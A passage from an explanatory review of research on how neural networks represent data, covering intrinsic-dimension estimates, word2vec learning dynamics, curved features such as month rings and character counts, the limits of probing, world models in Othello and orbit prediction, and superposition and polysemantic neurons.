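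Cheng and colleagues then trained small classifiers on each layer's activations. Across the peak, the classifiers became worse at detecting surface properties, such as sentence length, but reached their best accuracy, or nearly their best, at detecting whether a sentence was grammatical and whether it made sense. In OPT, where the peak came later, the change in accuracy also came later. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the peak marks the model's first full analysis of grammar and meaning. They also found that models with earlier peaks predicted text better (a rank correlation of 0.65), but the 15 data points came from only five models.

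The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. In the language models, accuracy on grammar and meaning stayed high after the estimate had peaked and fallen. Abstract information thus appeared while the estimate was high and remained when it was low, so neither a high nor a low value reliably indicates it. The studies also used different methods. Valeriani and colleagues averaged activations over all positions and examined nearest neighbours, while Cheng and colleagues used the last position and trained classifiers.

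In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) found that layers with higher estimated dimension also better predicted people's brain responses to language. This fits the abstraction account, but any two quantities that peak in the middle of a network will correlate across its layers.

Cheng and colleagues' controls show that the peak depends on training. Untrained models had no peak, and the peak grew during the training of Pythia, whose developers published intermediate versions. It also nearly vanished when the researchers shuffled the words of the text. This is odd if the estimate counts the ways in which the inputs can vary. Shuffling removes the constraints on which word can follow which, so shuffled text should vary in at least as many ways as ordinary text.

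### Later measurements

In 2025 and 2026, researchers found similar figures in many more language models, all pretrained to predict text. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) tested 28 open-weight models, mainly on multiple-choice questions. Most of the estimates were between 5 and 37, for layers with 768 to 4,096 coordinates. The peak was clear in the outputs of the MLP blocks but less distinct in the residual stream, where Cheng and colleagues had found theirs. The residual stream is the running total to which each block adds its output.

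Joshi and colleagues also checked whether a low estimate in the last layer goes with better performance, as it does in the image classifiers. The relationship was weak and varied between data sets, and it disappeared when they included every model that did better than the baseline. The correlation of 0.94 therefore doesn't hold for language models in general.

In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) studied six smaller models with 124 million to 1.5 billion weights. The estimated dimension was 1% to 3% of the number of coordinates, or about 8 to 23 for a layer with 768 coordinates. Mabrok describes the profile across layers as an hourglass rather than a hump, so the results are more consistent on the size of the estimates than on exactly how they vary from layer to layer.

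*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) replicated the peak in six models of 7 to 14 billion weights and then compared matched sentences. One test replaced each "and" between a sentence's clauses with "that", which nests the clauses inside one another. From around the peak onwards, all six models had higher dimension estimates for the nested sentences. But the estimates also generally rose with the length of the input, from sentences of about ten words to passages of 100. An estimate for a language model therefore depends on the text used to test it as well as on the model.

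### Can a layer add dimensions?

Schulte and Rügamer do not dispute these measurements, but they argue that the estimates can't be the intrinsic dimension of the representations. Their argument starts from a limit on how far a layer can stretch distances. A function f is Lipschitz if there is a constant L such that, for all x and y,

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

Linear layers, convolutions, pooling and the usual activation functions all meet this condition, and so does any chain of them.

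If the data lie on a d-dimensional surface, a small ball of radius r around a point contains a share of the data roughly proportional to rᵈ. A layer f that stretches distances by at most a factor of L sends everything in that ball into a ball of radius R = Lr. Since r = R/L, the new ball contains at least a share proportional to Rᵈ. If the output had a higher dimension D, the share would shrink like Rᴰ and fall below that minimum for small enough R. So the output can have fewer than d dimensions, but not more.

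The estimates still rise over the early layers of almost every network researchers have measured. A constant error in the estimator would not explain this rise, because subtracting the same amount from every layer's estimate leaves the differences between layers unchanged. Because each category of images might lie on its own separate surface, Schulte and Rügamer also measured single ImageNet categories in label-trained classifiers, and those estimates rose too.

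The argument is strongest for these image classifiers, where the measurements cover whole layers. Standard attention, the operation that transformers use to combine positions, is Lipschitz only when its inputs are bounded. A bigger difficulty is that researchers usually measure a transformer at a single position, whose activations depend on many positions in the layer below. The dimension at that position can therefore rise from one layer to the next, even though the dimension of the whole layer can't. For example, the class token of a vision transformer starts identical for every image, so its dimension begins at zero and has to rise.

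For text, Schulte and Rügamer have a separate argument that also covers single positions. A language model has a finite vocabulary, so it can receive only finitely many prompts of any given length. With 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens. Because this number is finite, some smallest distance separates the different representations, and a ball around any representation with a radius below that distance contains no others. The true intrinsic dimension is therefore zero in every layer, including at the peak. Schulte and Rügamer extend the result to prompts of any finite length. They don't apply it to images, because the scene in front of a camera varies continuously.

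### What the estimates follow

To find out what the estimates do reflect, Schulte and Rügamer examined the distances between representations in versions of Llama, Mistral and Pythia pretrained on text. All the distances grew from layer to layer. In the early layers, the distance to the nearest neighbour grew about as much as the distance to the 64th nearest.

Growth of this kind raises the estimate. If r₁ is 1 and r₂ is 1.1 for every point, the estimate is 1/log 1.1, or 10.5. Adding 1 to both distances lowers the ratio to 2.1/2 and nearly doubles the estimate, to 20.5, without introducing a new variable.

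The lengths of the activation vectors grew in much the same way as the distances. That can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying every distance by the same factor leaves the ratios unchanged. The shape of the cloud of points must change too. Schulte and Rügamer measured its shape with von Neumann entropy. If pᵢ is the share of the total variance along principal component i, the entropy is

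S = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

and eˢ can be read as an effective number of directions. If eight directions share the variance equally, eˢ is 8. If one direction has 90% of it and the other seven split the rest evenly, eˢ is only about 1.7.

Across the layers of the three language models, the entropy rose and fell much as the dimension estimates did. Schulte and Rügamer found a similar match in convolutional classifiers and in vision transformers, including the label-free DINOv3. They propose that the profiles mainly reflect how widely the variance is spread over linear directions. This would also explain the result for shuffled text, if a trained model spreads meaningful sentences over more directions than shuffled ones.

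They show that the curves look alike, but not that the spread of variance causes the estimates. Ansuini and colleagues had also found that one linear measure, the number of principal components needed for 90% of the variance, had a similar profile in VGG-16 whether its weights were trained or random. TwoNN gave clearly different profiles for the trained and random networks, so the estimates may contain some information that linear measures miss.

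*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) describes another way an estimate of dimension can mislead. If one coordinate of a two-dimensional surface is stretched enormously, a finite sample of points looks like a line, and the measured dimension is 1. A layer that shrinks the long direction again can raise the estimate to 2 without changing the surface's actual dimension.

### Dimension at a chosen scale

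One possible reply is that the true dimension, strictly defined, was never the useful quantity. Facco and colleagues made this point when they introduced TwoNN. A molecule with N atoms can in principle move in 3N directions, and a correct estimator would give that number with unlimited data. They call it "clearly irrelevant for practical purposes", because forces between the atoms allow hardly any movement in most directions. They wanted to count the "soft" directions, in which the molecule moves noticeably.

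By that standard, a dimension of zero for text is correct but uninformative. The Lipschitz argument concerns balls whose radius shrinks to zero, but neighbours in a real sample are some distance apart. At that distance, a layer can stretch the data along a direction where it previously varied too little to affect the estimate, so the estimated dimension can rise without contradicting the theorem.

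In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) discuss Schulte and Rügamer's objection and develop a version of this reply. They argue that the estimates measure real properties of the representations, but different properties at different scales. Their main test used Qwen3-8B and 10,000 passages that each ended in a noun. They varied the number of different nouns from 1 to 10,000 and applied Gride at several scales, where scale k means comparing the distances to the (k/2)th and kth nearest neighbours.

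With 100 nouns, there are 100 passages for each. At scale 16, Gride compares the 8th and 16th neighbours, which usually end in the same noun, so the estimate reflects how the representation of one noun varies with context. At scale 512, it compares the 256th and 512th neighbours, which must end in different nouns from the original passage because only 99 other passages share its noun. The estimate then reflects how different nouns are arranged. Osman and colleagues confirmed in eight models the prediction that this change begins when the number of nouns reaches 10,000/k.

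The scale can change which kind of word appears to have richer representations. When Osman and colleagues used 25 nouns and 25 prepositions, with 400 passages per word, prepositions had higher dimension estimates than nouns. In an ordinary sample, which contained more than 2,600 different nouns but only about 43 prepositions, nouns had the higher estimates in nearly every layer.

The peak in the middle layers still appeared in this test, both within single nouns and across many of them. Some settings also produced a second, sharper peak, which Osman and colleagues consider an artefact. The comparison between "and" and "that" is also fairly reliable, since those sentences have almost the same words, the same length and the same kind of final word.

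The reply therefore works for some claims. An estimate at a stated scale reasonably describes how points are arranged around one another, and it can show where in a network that arrangement changes. But an estimate of 20 doesn't necessarily mean that there are 20 variables, and comparing two kinds of text requires matching them first. The evidence linking the peak to abstraction also has to come from the classifiers that Cheng and colleagues trained, because many arrangements unrelated to meaning could produce the same estimate.

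### The dimension of a training problem

Some researchers use "intrinsic dimension" for a property of training. In 2018, Li, Farkhoor, Liu and Yosinski asked how many adjustable numbers a network needs to learn a task. They fixed the starting weights θ₀ and a random matrix P, set the weights to θ₀ + Pz, and trained only the short list z. The intrinsic dimension of the task is the shortest length of z that gives nearly the performance of full training. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta applied the idea to fine-tuning pretrained language models in 2020. According to Cheng and colleagues, the low dimensions found in such work motivated LoRA, a popular method that fine-tunes a model by training small matrices. These results concern changes to the weights, so a task can have a low dimension in this sense even if the network's activations vary in many directions.

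### Compact representations that mix every factor

A low dimension does limit what a layer can contain. If a layer truly has three dimensions, no Lipschitz network that takes it as input can recover four factors that vary continuously and independently, because a Lipschitz map cannot increase dimension. At least one factor must be missing or tied to the others. A dimension estimate made at a finite scale is only a rough guide to this limit, since it can miss directions in which the activations vary slightly.

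The dimension estimate is local, so a low value doesn't mean that a few features describe everything the network represents. The directions that vary around a sentence about cooking may differ from those around a sentence about tax law. A language model could have an estimate of 10 around every sentence and still use thousands of features in total.

Even a representation with no spare dimensions can be hard to interpret. Let s₁ to s₄ be the horizontal position, vertical position, size and colour of the toy squares, and suppose a layer has four neurons:

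h₁ = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄)/2

h₂ = (s₁ − s₂ + s₃ − s₄)/2

h₃ = (s₁ + s₂ − s₃ − s₄)/2

h₄ = (s₁ − s₂ − s₃ + s₄)/2

This layer has four dimensions, the fewest that can represent all four factors, yet every neuron mixes all of them. These equations only rotate the axes, so a layer with one neuron per factor would have exactly the same distances between images. TwoNN, Gride and the entropy would therefore give identical results for both layers, even though a person could interpret individual neurons only in the layer with one neuron per factor.

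The dimension would stay at four even if the first neuron computed h₁ + h₂³ instead of h₁, and a linear probe can't fully undo that mixture. Adding 96 neurons of independent noise to the readable layer would raise its dimension to 100, but each factor would still have its own neuron.

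## Why does learning to predict produce organised features?

Training without labels adjusts a network's weights to reduce an error that doesn't measure whether the features are organised. Any explanation of why organised features form anyway has to start with how training changes a hidden layer, and in some networks training barely changes it.

Theorists call it lazy training when a network learns to give the correct output while its hidden layer computes practically the same thing as before. For example, a network might have one input x, 10,000 hidden neurons and the output Σ aᵢwᵢx, where wᵢ is the weight into neuron i and aᵢ is the weight out of it. If every weight starts at 1 or −1, and half of the products aᵢwᵢ are 1 and half are −1, the products sum to 0. If the correct sum is 1, training can reach it by changing every wᵢ by only 0.0001 in the right direction, because 10,000 × 0.0001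 = 1.

Now suppose the weights start at about 0.001. The products have to average 0.0001, so the weights must grow to about 0.01, ten times their starting size, which makes this rich training. With many inputs, the weights grow mainly in the directions that reduce the error, so the hidden layer takes its structure from the data. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) gives two common tests for rich training: the weights must move well away from where they started, and they must pick out the parts of the data that matter for the target.

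A lazy network can predict well, but any recognisable feature in it comes from its random starting weights. Trained networks detect faces and outline objects much better than untrained ones, which suggests that the trained networks learned at least partly in the rich way.

### Broad categories before fine ones

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, solved a case of rich training exactly. Their two-layer linear network computes ŷ = W₂W₁x, which a single matrix could also compute. The extra layer affects only how the network learns, which makes such networks useful for isolating the effect of depth, according to *Make Haste Slowly* (2025).

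Their example has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. In a slightly extended version, all four grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). The network receives an item and must output its properties.

A singular value decomposition splits this table of items and properties into separate patterns, each with a strength s. One pattern is what all four items have in common, and another is the contrast between animals and plants. If a is the amount of a pattern that the network has learned, then in suitable units of time

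da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The factor s − a is the error that remains. The factor a is there because each layer's weights learn through the other layer's, so learning is very slow while both are small. If a starts at a tiny value ε, the network has almost completely learned the pattern by the time

t = (1/s) log(s/ε)

With ε = 0.001, the four patterns develop like this:

| Pattern | Strength | Time to learn | Share learned at t = 2.5 |
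|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all four | 2.65 | 3.0 | 99.5% |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 4.3 | 77% |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 6.9 | 13% |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 6.9 | 13% |

At t = 2.5, the network's output for "flies" is 0.51 for the canary, 0.38 for the salmon and 0.06 for the oak. It already distinguishes animals from plants, but it still partly attributes flying to the salmon. Saxe and colleagues compare such temporary errors to the false beliefs that children hold at some stages of development. In a network with a single layer of weights, a follows da/dt = s − a instead. Every pattern then reaches the same share of its final strength at the same time, so depth makes the network learn broad categories first.

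The hidden layer changes in the same order. The canary and the salmon first move together, away from the oak and the rose, and only later move apart. The solution fixes these positions only up to a rotation, so no single neuron has to stand for "animal".

In this theory, a network learns the strongest patterns in its data first, and these match broad categories only if the data are structured that way. If the canary and the rose shared ten properties because both were yellow, the network would learn to separate yellow things from the rest before it separated animals from plants. The solution also assumes uncorrelated inputs and small starting weights.

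Saxe and colleagues chose the properties and paired them with the items, so their network was effectively trained on labels. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the analysis to predicting the next word, where the targets come from the text itself. It also shows that the order in which the network learns patterns depends on the loss. With a suitably weighted squared error, the network learns them all at the same time.

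### What word counts put into word vectors

The best test of the theory on real text uses word2vec, a 2013 method that learns one vector wᵢ for each word i without labels. Training raises the inner product wᵢ·wⱼ for words that occur near each other in text and lowers it for random pairs.

Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j occur together. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that the ideal inner product is the pointwise mutual information (PMI),

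log [Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ)]

which is zero if the two words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts. But 10,000 words with 200 numbers each can't match every entry of a table with 10,000 rows and columns, so the result left open which approximation word2vec learns.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues answered this for a close approximation of word2vec's loss. If W is the matrix of word vectors, training minimises ‖WWᵀ − M‖², where

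Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

M and the PMI nearly agree for two words that occur together three times as often as chance predicts, where M is 1 and the PMI is about 1.1. But if the words never occur together, M is −2 and the PMI is minus infinity. A direct fit to the PMI therefore uses most of its capacity to fit pairs that hardly ever occur.

Minimising this error amounts to finding the strongest eigenvectors of M, the independent patterns that combine to rebuild the table. When the weights start small, the model learns these patterns one at a time, strongest first, along the same S-shaped curves as in the canary and salmon example. For random starting weights, part of the derivation is still a conjecture, but experiments on two billion words and word pieces from Wikipedia matched its predictions well.

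The strongest patterns are easy to recognise. The words closest to the first are names such as "jones", "scott" and "gary"; those closest to the second include "government" and "council", and those closest to the third include "adjacent" and "located". The hundredth is close to "il", "northern", "di" and "worker", which have no obvious connection. The recognisable features in these models are mostly the strong ones, so examining only the top few would make the rest seem more recognisable than they are. Individual coordinates need not mean anything, because rotating all the vectors together leaves the loss unchanged.

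Word2vec is best known for completing analogies by arithmetic. For example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lies close to the vector for "queen". Word2vec got 68.0% of a standard set of analogies right, compared with 65.1% for the approximate model and 66.3% for factorising M directly, with no gradual training. Factorising the PMI matrix the same way got only 8.4%. M, a table of word-pair statistics, therefore contains almost all the information word2vec uses to complete analogies.

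Counts could produce this arithmetic if "royal" and "female" each multiply a word's chance of appearing near any other word by a factor that doesn't depend on the other attribute. Logarithms turn the factors into sums, so going from "man" to "king" adds the same list of numbers as going from "woman" to "queen". *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) derives the arithmetic from a model of this kind. The model also accounts for an odd earlier finding that analogies survive after researchers delete every pair of words involved in them, such as "king" and "queen", from the text. They survive because many other words still carry the same two attributes.

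Karkada and colleagues found that in real analogies, a difference such as "went" minus "going" is spread over a handful of strong patterns and mixed with noise from many weak ones. As training adds patterns, the difference first becomes clearer and then noisier, so more training can blur a linear feature even while the loss keeps falling.

### How a calendar becomes a circle

Some features are curved shapes rather than straight directions. In the activation spaces of several language models, the months of the year form a ring and the years of history form a curve. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives both shapes from a symmetry in text. How often two months occur together, for example, depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year, not on which months they are.

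Four seasons are enough to show how this works. Suppose M is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. Factorising this table gives each season three coordinates, plus one that is the same for all four:

| Season | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Summer | 0 | 0.63 | −0.22 |
| Autumn | −0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
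| Winter | 0 | −0.63 | −0.22 |

The first two coordinates place the seasons around a circle in the right order. The third alternates between up and down, which adds a small ripple.

Any table with this symmetry has waves as its eigenvectors. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, a wave of frequency k has amplitude

√(2σ / (1 + σ²k²))

where σ sets how slowly it falls off. Slow waves are therefore the largest, and they give the overall shape, while faster ones add ripples. For months, which repeat, the shape is a closed ring. Years don't repeat, so they form an open curve. For the 48 contiguous American states, the largest waves vary slowly across the map.

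The waves also explain why a linear probe can read a date from a curve. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and the approximation improves with each wave added. A successful linear probe is therefore no evidence that the network stores the year along a line.

To test how robust the ring is, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues erased every entry for two months occurring together from the co-occurrence table for 25,000 words of Wikipedia. The months still formed a ring in the right order (leaving out May, which is also a verb). Other words also carry information about the calendar, since "ski" occurs near "December" more than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. The seasonal pattern gets stronger as the number of seasonal words grows, and the researchers erased only 144 entries. They could not rebuild the ring from the words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season.

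This is strong evidence about the cause of the ring, at least in word vectors, because the experiment changed the data, not just the analysis. The predicted curves also match the activations of large language models, but the proofs don't cover these models because they represent a word differently depending on its context. The theory also didn't explain hierarchies, such as animals and kinds of animal, but *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) has since traced those to word co-occurrence as well.

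### Boards, maps and beliefs

A ring that reflects word counts could exist in a language model without affecting its answers. The same doubt had arisen from an early experiment with the board game Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a GPT-style network on lists of moves. The network had to predict legal moves and never received the rules or the board. It had eight layers with 512 activations each, and its vocabulary was the 60 squares on which a player can place a disc.

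The researchers trained probes that could read the state of the board from the activations, though only non-linear probes worked well. They then tested whether the network used this information. The forum post *Large language models learn to represent the world* explains that they adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probes indicated a slightly different board, then let the network continue predicting moves. Its predicted moves were now legal on the altered board.

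Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network does represent the board linearly. The original probes classified discs as black or white, but the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "theirs" on White's turn, and a linear probe cannot read this kind of combination, as with the two on-off neurons in the toy squares. Using probes for "mine" and "theirs", Nanda and colleagues could steer the network's moves by adding vectors to its activations. So whether a feature counts as linear can depend on which label a researcher tries.

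Gurnee and Tegmark reported in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) that linear probes could read the latitude and longitude of places, and the dates of historical events, from a language model pretrained on text. The theory of word counts gives a good reason to expect this. But a probe's success alone doesn't show that the model uses these coordinates when it answers a question about geography.

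In 2024, Engels and colleagues went further by changing the activations within the circles for days and months. When they did this while pretrained language models solved problems such as "five months after November", the answers changed accordingly. A circle suits this task because moving forward five months is a rotation, and going past December needs no special rule.

Predicting some data requires a particular kind of organisation. Suppose coin A lands heads 90% of the time and coin B 10%. Someone flips one of them without revealing which, and after each flip there is a 10% chance that they switch to the other coin. If both coins are equally likely at first, one head raises the probability of coin A to 0.9, or 0.82 after allowing for a switch. This number captures everything in the past flips that helps predict the next one, so a perfect predictor has to keep track of it in some form.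 With three hidden states instead of two, the probabilities can be plotted as a point in a triangle. In 2024, Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on such sequences and found that a linear map of the activations reproduced the intricate pattern these points form. They found this by fitting the map, without intervening on the network to test whether it uses the pattern.

### Counting characters

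The most detailed study of a curved feature is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), first published in October 2025. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model pretrained on text and then fine-tuned, predicts line breaks in text of a fixed width. Such text is common in pretraining data, so predicting its line breaks lowers the model's loss. But the model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to infer the length of each token.

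The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model broke lines in the right places with high probability. They then grouped its activations by the number of characters so far in the line, from 1 to 150, and averaged each group. The 150 average vectors form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance.

A curve is a compromise that keeps neighbouring counts apart using only a few dimensions. If the counts lay along a straight line, each would have to be far enough from the next to stand out from noise, so the vector for 150 would be enormous. Giving each count its own direction would take 150 dimensions.

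Representing the count and the width as positions on curves also makes them easy to compare. The model has to compare the current character count with the width of earlier lines to detect that a line is nearly full. If each were a single number, an attention head could only multiply them, and the product would keep rising without peaking at the boundary. Two positions on a curve have their largest inner product when they line up. The researchers found heads that rotate one curve against the other, so that the inner product is largest when the count is slightly below the width. This rotation raises the cosine similarity of the best-matching count and width vectors from about 0.25 to close to 1. Several heads use different offsets, and together they precisely estimate how many characters remain.

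Gurnee and colleagues confirmed this by intervening on the model. Erasing the six-dimensional space from an early layer hurt the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. They also took a prompt with 42 characters on its last line, subtracted the average vector for 42 and added the one for another count. This changed whether the model broke the line or wrote "aluminum". The study shows both that the model represents the count and how it uses it, which very few studies of label-free features have done.

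Gurnee and colleagues' work is evidence against using probing as a first step. They began with probes and swapped activations, but made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a blend of position and line width. They found the right quantities by breaking the activations down into a learned dictionary of features.

### What a successful probe can hide

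In the counting study, the model stores the number of characters along a curve, and the attention heads need this curved shape. A linear probe still predicted the number with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), because it read a projection of the curve onto a line. That score alone would wrongly suggest that the model stores the count along a straight line.

A probe can also score well by learning the task itself, rather than by using structure already present in the model's activations. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, called a control task. Suppose a probe predicts the grammatical category of each word from a model's activations. For the control, researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random category, so that "dog" is always a 3 and "run" always a 7, and train the same kind of probe to predict these. Random categories follow no linguistic rule, so the probe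 can succeed only by memorising each word's number. If it scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control, the difference, called selectivity, is 5 points, and memorisation might explain most of its success. Simple probes tend to be more selective than flexible ones.

Control tasks don't show whether the network uses what the probe finds. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) gives an extreme case, using a simulated pole balanced on a cart. The controller had the exact state of the cart and pole, but the rule it used to predict what would happen next had added noise. Probes still read the state perfectly, with an R² of 1 at every noise level, while the controller's performance fell. A probe reads the representation at a single moment, so it can't detect an error in the rule for predicting the next one.

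### Accurate orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested a trained network for this kind of failure in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions on new systems had an R² above 0.9999.

The researchers then examined how the network generalised to related tasks. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, a little fine-tuning should be enough for it to predict forces, which follow directly from masses and positions. They fine-tuned it on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. After fine-tuning it on 10,000 systems, they searched for the formula that best described its force predictions. For one sample of systems, this was

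F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which depends on neither the distance nor the second mass. Each of five samples gave a different formula, all of them nonsense. A model that received the true masses, positions and velocities as inputs led to Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues also tested transformers trained on Othello. They assigned every board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on a few examples and checked whether it gave the same answer for different games that had led to the same board. The network scored 0.703, where 1 is perfect, but a network without pretraining scored 0.708. When they fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the results were often wrong but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real board. They conclude that the networks keep enough information about the board to find the legal moves, but not necessarily more.

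The apparent conflict with the earlier Othello experiments is mostly about what "the board" means. The intervention tested whether the network's moves were legal on the altered board, and a network that tracked only enough of the board to find legal moves would also pass. The earlier result is still good evidence that the network uses something like a board for the task it was trained on, but the later result shows that it doesn't automatically build on that board when it learns a new task.

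Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the orbit network's failure came from avoidable choices in its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own randomly initialised vector, so the network had to discover from data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues examined the trained vectors and found that it had done so only roughly: a linear probe recovered a bin's position with an R² of 0.86. Without accurate positions, a network can't compute distances, let alone gravity. In smaller experiments with a simple wave, they found

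1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the amount of training data. Ten times as many bins would therefore need about 14 times as much data for an equally good map.

Liu and colleagues then gave transformers the coordinates directly, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up. What the networks learned depended on how much of the past they received. With 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two past positions, the force rose to 0.999 and the shape fell to about 0.9. Newton's laws suggest why. If r is a planet's position, Δt the time between observations and F the force per unit of mass, then

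r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + Δt² F

A network that receives only a planet's last two positions has to compute the force to predict the next one. If it receives a long history, it can instead fit an ellipse to the positions and continue it, as Kepler did.

The reply is convincing evidence that the coding of the inputs matters, but weaker evidence that the second network learned Newtonian mechanics. Liu and colleagues used linear probes and reported the best layer for each quantity, but the original criticism was that probes can't show what a network builds on. Their simulated planets all orbited the same sun, so the force depended only on position and was far easier to represent than a law with two varying masses. Someone also had to know that two positions are enough. The network with the longer history predicted orbits more accurately, so training for accurate prediction favoured Kepler's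 ellipses over Newton's forces.

Larger networks don't necessarily close this gap. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) trained transformers to predict the next state in artificial worlds where some moves undo others. If one move leads from A to B, its inverse must lead from B to A, so a network could work out transitions missing from its training data. The networks learned every transition they had seen but got less than 1% of the missing ones right, whether they had 0.3 million weights or more than 5 million. The same network reached 97% when it learned instead from sequences that combined several moves.

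Systems that learn to act in simulated worlds can have the same problem. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three such systems on simple physical tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum, by having each one predict many steps ahead and comparing the predictions with what happened. Two of the systems, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, train partly on rewards, and they could earn high rewards while predicting badly. When the researchers planned with TD-MPC2's predictions alone, without the parts that had learned from rewards, the versions that learned from images did much worse at balancing a pole and swinging up the pendulum. The third system, LeWM, learns without rewards by predicting its own future representations, and its predictions weren't accurate enough to solve the tasks. Systems that learned from images often had trouble with velocity, which a single image doesn't show.

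## Can single neurons be read?

The face and sentiment neurons were each the best of a large set, so they reveal little about ordinary neurons. Many ordinary neurons seemed to researchers to make no sense. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier trained with labels, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two more from ResNet-50, also trained with labels. One responded to lipstick and wild boars, the other to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds.

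Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. If one is active, nobody can tell from that alone whether the image contains a lipstick or a boar. But whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on which things are judged to be related. Clock faces and combination locks are both round dials with marks around the edge, so a neuron that responded only to those two might be considered a dial detector. Much of the dispute that began in 2026 depends on judgements like this.

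### Four features on two axes

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built small networks that represent more features than they have neurons. Each input is a list of made-up features. Feature xᵢ is usually 0 and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into fewer numbers, h, and tries to rebuild it, so training needs no labels:

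h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training minimises the squared error Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Suppose there are four equally important features but only two hidden numbers. The network could give each number to one feature and drop the other two, always guessing their average value. Or it could put two features on each axis, pointing in opposite directions:

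h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = x₃ − x₄

When x₁ is 0.8 and the rest are 0, h₁ is 0.8. The decoder computes 0.8 for feature 1 and −0.8 for feature 2, and the ReLU turns the −0.8 into 0, so the reconstruction is perfect. The reconstruction is wrong only when both features on an axis are active together. With x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.5, h₁ is 0.3, and the network reconstructs them as 0.3 and 0.

If the features are active independently, the average squared errors are:

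| How often each feature is active | Two features kept, two dropped | Four features on two axes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 0.0066 | 0.00007 |
| 10% of the time | 0.062 | 0.0067 |
| Always | 0.17 | 0.67 |

Sharing works better as long as each feature is active less than about 57% of the time. It also requires the ReLU, because a purely linear network cannot remove the −0.8. When Elhage and colleagues trained both kinds of network, the linear one never represented more features than it had dimensions. The ReLU network did so once the features were rare enough, at first in opposite pairs and then in more complicated shapes. For example, five features can point to the corners of a pentagon. Each feature then leaks into its two neighbours at 31% of its strength, which a negative b can filter out. However the pentagon is rotated, at least four of the five features have a component along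 each axis, so both neurons would look polysemantic.

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. They also pointed out that a neuron is worth interpreting only if something makes its axis special, usually an activation function that acts on each neuron separately. Without one, the neurons' axes are no more special than any rotation of them.

Neurons can be mixed for reasons other than superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* lists three: features at right angles to each other that don't line up with the neurons, features represented non-linearly, and codes that combine parts without having separate features. The toy squares' layer, where four neurons each mixed all four factors, is an example of the first, since it had as many neurons as features. Even so, superposition became the standard explanation, and many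 researchers turned from neurons to sparse autoencoders.

### Descriptions, data sets and human judges

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI developed a score for how readable a neuron is. They used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model pretrained on text. GPT-4 wrote each description from passages marked with the neuron's activations. Then, given only the description and some text, it predicted the neuron's activation at each word. The automated description score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

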